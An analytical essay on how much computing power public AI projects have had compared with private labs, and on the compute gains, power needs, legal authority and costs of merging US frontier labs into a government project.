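Argonne National Laboratory had a much bigger goal for AuroraGPT, which it and Intel announced in May 2023. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* gave the target as one trillion parameters, with training starting on 256 of the roughly 10,000 nodes in the Aurora supercomputer. Argonne National Laboratory's project page, *AuroraGPT*, describes plans for models from 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. At a hackathon in May 2025, Argonne National Laboratory (2025) presented a model with 7 billion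 parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training it took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, one-eightieth of the compute used for Apertus. Meta had released a Llama model with the same size and token count in July 2023.

Delays to Argonne's Aurora supercomputer probably held back AuroraGPT, the laboratory's project to train language models for science. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) quotes the project's leader, Rick Stevens, calling such training "a big target for Aurora". But slides on the training, titled *AuroraGPT*, show that the run for the 7-billion-parameter model used 64 nodes, less than 1 percent of the machine. Thakur (2025), also titled *AuroraGPT*, describes an internal project paid for from the laboratory's own research fund, with eight groups working on everything from data to communications. Argonne's project page shows how the model's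 errors fell during training but doesn't compare its scores with those of private models.

Aurora could have handled a bigger job. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Intel team used about a tenth of the machine to train a model with 220 billion parameters. Training kept around 90 percent of its efficiency as the team scaled up from a much smaller group of chips. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 10 billion, and the rule of thumb for estimating compute counts only those. The team stopped after 100 billion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of AuroraGPT's. The run is good evidence that Aurora can train models of this size, but it shows almost nothing about how good those models could be.

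Argonne's researchers have many alternatives to AuroraGPT. Thakur lists about 30 models on the laboratory's internal service, four of which are versions of AuroraGPT. The current service also offers models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026).

The Energy Department is relying on a private company, Arcee AI, to build its next model, Genesis-Science-1. Although the department has its own supercomputers, Arcee will find the compute and train the model, while the national laboratories supply data, set research tasks and check the results (Arcee AI, 2026). Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that it will be the first of several open models. India's government also relies on companies to build models. Kalash writes that the IndiaAI Mission gives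 domestic developers public money and computing, and cites reports that the state could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI.

### How far behind the public models were

One way to measure the delay is to find when a private lab had used as much compute as each public model. OpenAI used about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. Microsoft and Nvidia used about 8.6 × 10^23 for a model they announced in October 2021. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

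| Public model | Training compute (FLOP) | Date | A private lab had used more by | Lag of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | September 2025 | March 2023 | 30 months |
| Salamandra 7B | 6.0 × 10^23 | February 2025 | October 2021 | 40 months |
| AuroraGPT 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | May 2025 | May 2020 | 60 months |

The lags for Salamandra and AuroraGPT exaggerate how far behind the laboratories were, because companies also train small models when they want something cheap to run. Apertus is a fairer comparison, and its MMLU score suggests a similar delay. OpenAI reported 70 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, 34 months before Apertus. However, the two teams ran the test differently.

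The gap at the time of release was larger than these dates suggest. By 2024 xAI had enough chips for the run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier rough calculation. That is 52 times the compute of Apertus. If the largest runs quadruple every year, it is worth

ln 52 / ln 4 ≈ 2.9 years of growth.

Switzerland could have closed some of this gap without buying more hardware by giving one project all of Alps for a year, though every other scientist who uses the machine would have had to wait. At the efficiency in the team's 90-day estimate, the project could have performed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over ten times the compute of Apertus and more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, but only a fifth of the hypothetical xAI run.

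### China's state institute and its private labs

In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the city and national governments support, released Wu Dao 2.0. For a short time, it appeared to be the largest AI model in the world, with 1.75 trillion parameters. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) notes that this was about 10 percent more than Google's largest model and ten times as many as GPT-3. BAAI claimed that the model matched or beat the best results on nine benchmarks, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023).

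Wu Dao 2.0's parameter count is misleading because the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each input. BAAI also published too little about its training data for anyone to work out the compute. Still, only a year after GPT-3, the institute produced a model that serious observers compared with it, so a state body can evidently move quickly.

Chinese companies were already working at a similar scale. Two months earlier Huawei had presented a model with up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of its own chips (*PanGu-α* (2021)). The project was partly a state effort, because Huawei's partners included Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen. By the end of the year Baidu had trained a model with 260 billion parameters, which it said gave superior results on 68 Chinese language tasks (*PLATO-XL* (2021)).

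In 2022, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a company that grew out of the university, released GLM-130B. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) lists it with 130 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens, so training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly as much as GPT-3 two years earlier. Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor who had led the work on Wu Dao, was also one of the leaders of GLM-130B.

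After that, companies took over the lead. Alibaba trained its first Qwen models on up to 3 trillion tokens in 2023, over seven times as many as GLM-130B had, while BAAI moved on to smaller open models. DeepSeek, which a hedge fund finances, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute was

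6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

half as much as Apertus. DeepSeek reported 88.5 percent on MMLU. It did this nine months before the Swiss release, with chips that US export controls had already restricted.

The state mostly contributed resources that the companies could build on. BAAI assembled a large collection of Chinese text, which other developers used. *Psy-LLM* (2023) describes one model that used it, WenZhong. The paper also says universities and research institutes often lack the computing power to train large models themselves. Public universities also educated many of the researchers the companies later hired.

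This comparison gives some reason to doubt that a state laboratory in a democracy could keep up with private companies. China's government can direct money, data and people more freely than the US government can, yet private companies still produced the best Chinese models. But China never gave BAAI resources on the scale of a national AGI project, so its failure to keep up doesn't show that a well-funded institute would have failed too. The Chinese companies were also less independent of the state than American labs are. The Chinese experience best fits a partnership in which public institutions do research and train people while companies compete to build the models.

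### What more money would change

None of these projects shows what a government could do at full effort. Apertus probably cost less to train than a modern fighter jet costs, and AuroraGPT used a small part of a machine that was mostly doing other science. Congress could remove the chip shortage by paying for chips and reserving them for one project, though any large appropriation brings delays.

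Money would also pay for much of the work that follows the main training run, such as hiring experts to write problems and judge answers. The limits on data are harder to remove with money. A government could license books and articles, but ignoring website owners' objections would be awkward while its own courts were hearing copyright cases against private labs. If the Swiss restrictions lowered Apertus's scores by several points, a public project in another democracy might have to accept a similar loss or change the law.

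The most worrying shortfall is in know-how, because Apertus and Salamandra performed worse than company models trained with about the same compute. The Salamandra team writes that the leading companies can afford the computing power and, "perhaps more importantly", know how to use it well. Some of this knowledge consists of unpublished methods for choosing data and tuning models. A government project could hire people who know these methods if it could match the labs' pay.

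Lack of practice may explain much of the remaining gap. Meta had trained several generations of Llama before Llama 3.3, whereas Apertus was the Swiss team's first model at that scale. The team could test this by training a second 70B model with the same compute and the same rules on data. If the new model came close to Llama 3.3, a government project could expect to catch up in skill within a few attempts. If it was still 10 points behind, a government would probably need to bring in experienced people from the labs, however many chips it had.

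## How much computing power a merger of private resources would give

A government that took over the private sector's chips would have far more computing power than any public laboratory has had. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the training compute of xAI's Grok 3, the largest run when they wrote, and roughly 10,000 times that of GPT-4. They assumed ample money and political support so they could focus on physical limits such as chips and electricity, and they did not recommend or predict such a project.

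### Two ways of counting the chips

One estimate is based on a project that gets $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA's budget at its peak, and spends 80 percent of the money on hardware. At an assumed price of about $45,000 per H100-equivalent, the first year's spending would buy 4.3 million. Because a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, the total after three years would be about 17 million.

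All of these chips then train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. They use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. The result is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (244 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP,

where 2.2 × 10^10 is the number of 16-bit operations per second that a dollar buys and 8.64 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 100 days.

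The other method starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho multiplied the company's data center revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI computing and subtracted depreciation. This gave them $99 billion of hardware already in the country. Extending the sales trend added about $230 billion a year, for a total of 27 million H100-equivalents. They write that these could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but this seems too high. At the same speed and utilization as before, the answer is

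(27 × 10^6) × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP.

To reach 3 × 10^29, the chips would have to run at 65 percent of their theoretical speed. The error matters little because the corrected figure is close to the headline estimate of 2 × 10^29. The chip count also omits Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, so it is probably too low.

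### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho think a national project could speed up the growth of training compute by about two years, which is a little generous. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about August 2029, 20 months after their date for a national project. With fivefold growth, the gap would be only about a year.

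Public money accounts for little of this gain. Berg and Ho noticed that $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's AI hardware. In their estimate, the government would mostly be paying for chips that companies would have bought anyway. The gain comes mainly from putting those chips under one owner and using nearly all of them for a single training run.

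They estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, assuming it still devoted the same fraction of its chips to its biggest run as labs do now. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so merging would provide about one year's growth. To get the rest of the speed-up, the project would have to stop most other work on its chips for 100 days. Much of its capacity would otherwise go to that work, since a single frontier run uses only about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

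Newer data make it possible to check the gain from merging. The table shows how much computing power the five best-equipped American labs used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Lab | H100-equivalents, best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
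| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. That gain equals nine to eleven months of growth at the usual rates. Merging only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would double OpenAI's compute, which equals about half a year of growth. To get the four- or fivefold gain, a government would also have to take chips from Google's and Meta's other businesses or from cloud companies.

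A government could instead spend $244 billion a year on top of what companies spend. Worldwide AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so this would add about a quarter. Even if manufacturers could meet the extra demand, the supply of new chips would rise by only as much as it already grows in three months. They probably couldn't meet it quickly, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the semiconductor supply chain as increasingly strained. A large government order would also push prices up further.

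The extra money would still give one project about a fifth of the world's new AI chips, compared with the 10 to 15 percent of existing chips that OpenAI used in late 2025. But no such project began in 2025. If Congress started funding one in January 2027, the three years of spending would end in December 2029. Chips should be cheaper by then, so the same money would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If Epoch AI's trend holds, private runs would reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, so the government would be only about half a year ahead.

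### The mistake in the power estimate

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They started from the usual 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads, which gives 38 gigawatts. They then assumed that hardware becomes 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which roughly halves the total. The figures fit only if they also multiplied the power by the 40 percent utilization listed among their assumptions.

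This appears to be a mistake. The 40 percent measures how much of a chip's theoretical arithmetic goes into training. The rest is lost largely because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and a waiting chip still draws a lot of power. Without the extra factor, the project needs

7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts.

Other figures support the larger number. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) expected 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026 and 550 in 2027. The table applies these and other ratios to 27 million H100-equivalents.

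| Basis | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Gigawatts for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 0.27 | 7.4 |
| Dean, 2026 and 2027 | 0.55–0.70 | 15–19 |
| World stock, January 2026 | At least 0.67 | At least 18 |
| Berg and Ho, corrected | 0.69 | 18.5 |
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 | 23 |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 29 |

Berg and Ho concluded that electricity would not be a bottleneck compared with chips. They pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants due in 2027, which would be enough for their published figure but less than half of what the corrected figure requires. If the project got all of that power, it could run about 13 million H100-equivalents and perform 9 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The computing power lost to the electricity shortfall equals about half a year of growth, a large part of the speed-up they claimed.

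They also suggested enlarging a planned site at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and drawing power from nearby plants. This would take about 2 percent of the generating capacity in Texas or 6 percent in Pennsylvania, which they thought local people would barely notice. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 10 percent and 29 percent, which people would notice. Money isn't the obstacle, because scaling up their $8 billion estimate for the power plants gives about $20 billion, which is very little compared with the cost of the chips.

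The correction matters most for a project that puts every chip in one place, which Berg and Ho examined because it was the hardest case. Chips already running have electricity, so a government that left them where they were would need no new power plants, but it would have to train one model across many distant sites. Google has trained a model across more than one data center, but nobody appears to have done it with anything like 27 million H100-equivalents.

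### How the estimate looks in late 2026

The chips have arrived sooner than Berg and Ho expected. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continues through the end of 2026, the world will then have the equivalent of about 52 million. The United States has received 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022, and at that share it will have about 37 million. It therefore probably passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, a year or more ahead of their schedule. If all 37 million were running and could work together, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

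Private AI investment in the United States has also reached the level of the hypothetical government program, so the forecast was conservative about both chips and money.

The largest known training runs haven't kept pace with fivefold annual growth. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth at that rate would have taken the record to about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. Labs rarely publish these figures now, so larger runs may have gone unreported.

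A shortage of chips can't fully explain the lack of a much larger known training run. If OpenAI had used all the computing power it had at the end of 2025 to train one model for 100 days, it could have performed about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, 24 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives several reasons why companies have held back. A very large run would occupy a company's chips for months, and most companies would have to link several data centers, which is less efficient. Labs also found that they could improve existing models by training them to reason, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

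A lab that could already attempt a training run many times larger than Grok 4's, but prefers to spend its compute on other things, might do the same with 3.5 times as many chips. This weakens the argument that a merger is worthwhile because it would make a larger run possible.

### Who would lose their chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The range depends mainly on how long new chips take to install. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15 percent, so all five probably used less than half.

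The other users are varied. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves other companies. Google and Meta use many chips to choose which videos, posts and advertisements people see. Smaller AI developers need chips to train their models, and many businesses run free models such as DeepSeek's. Others use AI to generate images and sound, study biology or control robots. About a tenth of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China, where the US government can't seize it.

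A government that took only the labs' share of computing power would mainly affect the labs' own customers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training, and the other half to serve around a billion people. If a merged project cut off every customer, it would roughly double its research compute, a gain equal to between five and six months of growth, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

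To get much more than that, the project would have to take machines from companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Recommendation systems would be hard to give up. Meta largely credits them for a 30 percent increase in the time people spend on Instagram videos, and its advertising income pays for its data centers. Cloud customers would struggle to replace the computing they lost. By May 2026, the price of renting a chip had already risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of computing for AI agents, with everyday users moving to smaller, cheaper models. A seizure would make that shortage worse.

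Private labs are already concentrating chips without government involvement. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, while the world's has roughly tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if two leading labs together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and these growth rates continued, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five.

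A merger adds less computing power if the leading lab already has a larger share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11 percent of the world's working chips, and the United States as a whole had between six and seven times as many as OpenAI. Combining them would have been a gain worth about 15 months. If OpenAI's share rose to 20 percent, the multiple would fall below four and the gain to about 10 months.

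### What more chips can't shorten

The project would also need time to learn how to use so many chips. Berg and Ho warn that increasing training compute about a thousandfold takes many trial runs. A lab typically tests a new method on a series of small models, then on larger ones, before committing its biggest cluster. It can run some tests in parallel, but it needs their results to design the next ones. Some faults appear only at full scale, as the Swiss team found when it first used thousands of chips for Apertus. Berg and Ho suggest that such problems may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

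Suppose a new model takes twelve months. Four of these go on training and large experiments that more chips could shorten, and eight on steps that have to wait for earlier results. With 4.5 times as many chips, the work would take

8 + 4 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 8.9 months,

only about a quarter less. If the project used the chips to train a larger model instead, it might save no time at all.

More chips can also speed up a single training run only so much, because the model's weights change in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Extra chips let the model process more text in each step, but past a certain point the extra text barely improves the step. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer forever, because a rival that starts later can overtake a long run by using better chips and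 methods. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, growth will depend more on adding chips, which would make pooling more valuable.

Data could be another limit. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would suit a model with about 41 trillion parameters and need about 820 trillion tokens, 55 times as many as Apertus used. Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. The run would therefore need at least 82 percent of that text, and possibly more than exists.

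Berg and Ho's project could add images and video to its training data, or have existing models generate more. Epoch AI thinks one or the other will probably allow scaling to continue until 2030, but the project would need the data by the end of 2027. Extra chips can generate text quickly, but researchers still need more trial runs to find out which text improves the model.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

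In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and that the leading private company would have 15 to 20 million of them without a government merger. Berg and Ho estimate that three years of spending on NASA's scale would buy about the same number. Dean also expected China to unite most of its AI computing in one national effort, which would have about 12 percent of the world total, still less than the leading American company.

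The largest single run in Dean's forecast uses 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027, much less than Berg and Ho's. He counts in 16-bit arithmetic, so his figure is equivalent to 4 × 10^28 in their 8-bit terms, a fifth of their headline figure. Much of the difference comes from how the company he models uses its chips. By the end of 2027, it devotes 35 percent of its compute to research experiments, 22 percent to producing training data and only 20 percent to training runs. Dean calls this division a best guess.

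So far his forecasts have been too low for chips and apparently too high for training runs. He expected 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, while Epoch AI's growth rate implies about 52 million. He also expected a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest known so far, to finish in February 2026.

If Dean is right about how labs will divide their compute, a merged project would be unwise to put every chip into one run, because its experiments would stop for more than three months. It would do better to run more experiments at once. But human researchers can design and interpret only so many experiments, which limits the value of extra chips. Dean expects that limit to ease as AI takes over more of the research, making the supply of chips for experiments the main constraint. A merger of computing power would therefore help most after labs had automated much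 of their research.

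## What it would cost to convert private labs into a government project

Before the US government could pool the labs' chips and research, it would have to get control of the companies. It would need legal authority to do that and a lot of money to pay their owners. The new management would then have to keep the research going while changing the researchers' employer, workplace and rules.

### What the law allows

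So far, officials have threatened to use the Defense Production Act. It lets the president move the government's orders to the front of the line. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense and make companies accept contracts. These broader powers are largely untested, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and has rarely done anything similar since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic.

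How much the Act can compel depends on what officials ask for. A lab would struggle to refuse an order to serve the government before other customers. If officials demanded an existing model without the lab's usage restrictions, they would argue that it is the same product on different terms, while the lab would argue that it sells no such product. A demand to retrain the model would be the hardest to defend. The Act doesn't clearly let the government order a new product, and its regulations normally let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts decided that a lab expresses its own values through its model's behavior. Rozenshtein cites a prediction that a lab would obey under protest, since refusing is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

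None of this would make the state the lab's owner. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that the president can't seize private property without Congress's consent, and that the sections of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. The Act as a whole was due to expire at the end of September 2026. But Trump invoked its financing powers for the oil industry on October 22, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so at least those powers apparently survived. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties use the Act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense, but subsidizing a company is legally much easier than taking it from its shareholders.

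In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, without authorization from Congress, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The mills' own managers kept running them in the government's name. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to order the seizure. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks. The Defense Production Act still contained some seizure powers at the time, but the government told the Court that they were too slow for the emergency.

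A seizure could do a lab lasting damage even if courts reversed it after eight weeks, as they did with the steel mills in 1952. The mill owners got their workers and furnaces back, but some of a lab's researchers might have taken other jobs by then.

Congress could authorize a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would still require "just compensation" for the owners. In their Atlantic article *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, Wong and Shroff include this among the constitutional hurdles legal experts see.

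### Two confrontations in 2026

The government has already tried to coerce one lab without taking it over. Anthropic had barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

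Hegseth didn't carry out that threat. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label no administration had applied to an American company before. That same evening, OpenAI announced that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. The Pentagon had less reason to commandeer one lab when a rival was willing to sell. If the government merged all the labs, it would no longer have a rival to turn to.

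The Pentagon's supply chain risk label was narrower than Hegseth had suggested when he said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei replied that the formal notice only stopped contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*). Microsoft's lawyers read the notice the same way, and Microsoft kept selling Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

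The courts then disagreed about whether the label was legal. In August a judge in Northern California ruled against it (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The administration was divided too, with a senior Pentagon official reaffirming the blacklist in early September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

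Seven months after Hegseth's threat, the Pentagon had won an important ruling but apparently still didn't have Claude on the terms it wanted. That dispute was only about a contract, and the owners of a nationalized lab would have far more reason to sue.

The government got its way much faster in June, when it banned foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The ban therefore cut off Americans too, although the government hadn't ordered that and didn't own or run the company. Because the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, it showed on a small scale how security rules could affect research inside a government project. It isn't clear how much working time the company lost.

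### What the owners would be owed

Anthropic is the easiest lab to value because it has had a public share price since November 19. At the offering price of $83 it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the day just over $97, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The closing price gives

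$1.5 trillion × 97 ÷ 83 ≈ $1.75 trillion.

The company was worth about $2 trillion at the opening price, so the government's bill could have changed by $250 billion depending only on the hour used to value the company.

The closing value is about 5.5 percent of US GDP, or nearly 14 years of spending on a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, the interest would be about $79 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual operating costs at their third-quarter rate. The government would own a valuable company in return and could sell it later. It sold the General Motors shares it received in the 2009 rescue at a loss of more than $10 billion.

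OpenAI was still private in late November, when The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) described it as the industry's next major listing. A court would have to value it from private share sales and expert testimony. Assuming it were worth $1 trillion, the two labs together would cost $2.75 trillion, well over a year of federal borrowing. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own, and Alphabet would probably seek compensation for damage to its other businesses as well as for the lab.

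Courts generally try to ignore changes in value that the taking itself caused, so officials couldn't count on lowering a lab's price by threatening to nationalize it and waiting for the shares to fall. A temporary takeover could be expensive too. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner could claim compensation for the value of the customer routes it lost in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a government that took over a lab for three years and returned it without customers might owe a very large sum.

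The government could avoid paying by taking shares as a tax. Bernie Sanders's bill for a 50 percent public stake would do this through a one-time tax payable in equity, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's share of the tax would be worth about $875 billion at the closing price on its first day of trading. The companies would surely argue in court that taking half their shares is a seizure, even if Congress calls it a tax.

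Paying for the shares needn't cause much delay, because Congress could pass a law that transferred them at once and left the courts to settle the price later. But the government would then be committing itself to pay an unknown amount, and members of Congress would be voting to give enormous sums to people who are already very rich. According to The Korea Times, Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic. At the closing price, a takeover would pay the seven of them an average of $25 billion each at a time when the government needed them to stay.

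### Pay, equity and security clearances

The top salary on the main federal pay scale is just under $200,000. A researcher with a package worth $10 million a year earns about 50 times as much. Having a contractor run the project, as at Los Alamos, would help a lot, since the researchers wouldn't have to join the civil service. But federal law limits how much of each employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government on this kind of contract. The limit has been more than $600,000 a year in recent years, and agency heads can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A government project would need many of those exceptions, or a special law.

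The government would have to deal with researchers' shares as well as their salaries, because much of their pay comes as shares that the company hands over in stages, usually over several years. A takeover would compensate people for the shares they already owned, but the shares they hadn't yet received could become worthless, which would remove a strong reason to stay. The government could promise to pay the same value in cash on the original dates. If the unreceived shares made up 5 percent of Anthropic's value, this would cost about $88 billion. That might be money well spent, but it is more than Congress now provides for many whole departments.

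Schneier and Sanders propose civil-service pay for a failed lab. That pay would be much harder to impose on a lab whose employees had just become rich.

Security rules could exclude researchers who were willing to stay. The government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and AI research in the United States depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38 percent of the top researchers working at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Many of those from abroad have since become citizens, so the share without citizenship is lower than the share who earned their first degree abroad. But naturalized researchers can face longer checks if they have relatives in China.

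In late 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background checks, took about 250 days to process a new top secret clearance, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The effect on a lab depends on whether its staff can keep working while they wait.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers. A tenth resign on the day of the takeover, 30 percent of the rest aren't citizens, and clearances take eight months. If the government moves all the work behind a security fence immediately, the lab gets only

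1,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 4/12 = 210 researcher-years

of work in the first year. If everyone keeps working while the checks go on and the noncitizens have to stop after eight months, it gets

630 + 270 × 8/12 = 810.

If the noncitizens can move to unclassified research at that point, it gets 900. The resignations are the same in every case, so whether the project loses a tenth or four-fifths of the year's work depends entirely on how the government introduces secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted strict secrecy soon, which would make this choice hardest for his project.

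### Knowledge that nobody has written down

These calculations treat researchers as interchangeable. The blogger jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks this is badly wrong, as he explains in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The state can take over a steel mill's known process along with the building, but no AI lab has a reliable recipe. Training runs succeed or fail for reasons their designers don't understand, and a few people's judgment can decide whether a lab leads or ends up in the middle of the field. Much of what these people know is unwritten, so the state can't seize it.

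The essay uses a hypothetical conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon to show how coercion could destroy what the government wanted. Officials force the lab to produce a version of its model without certain refusals. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Over the next month, three or four important people leave. They are probably alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended and care most about the issue. Their teams have to be reorganized around people who don't know the systems as well.

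Investors then start to worry about politics, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work. That splits the staff into people with clearances and people without, and work slows further. Customers move to better models, so the lab loses revenue and the feedback it used for training. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

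The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt the financial part of jhallard's account, in which a public fight with the executive branch and the loss of senior researchers are enough to frighten investors. Anthropic had such a fight, and nine months later it completed the largest public offering in Wall Street's history. But the Pentagon never forced Anthropic to change a model, and nobody was trying to take the company over, so investors may have judged correctly that the risk was limited.

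The claim about unwritten knowledge is more persuasive, though the evidence for it is mixed. The essay points out that Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't caught up by early 2026. This suggests that a good team can do more together than its members could separately, so a merger that broke up teams could do harm even if everybody stayed. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built another frontier lab within a few years, and OpenAI stayed at the frontier without them, though both labs had years to recover from the split.

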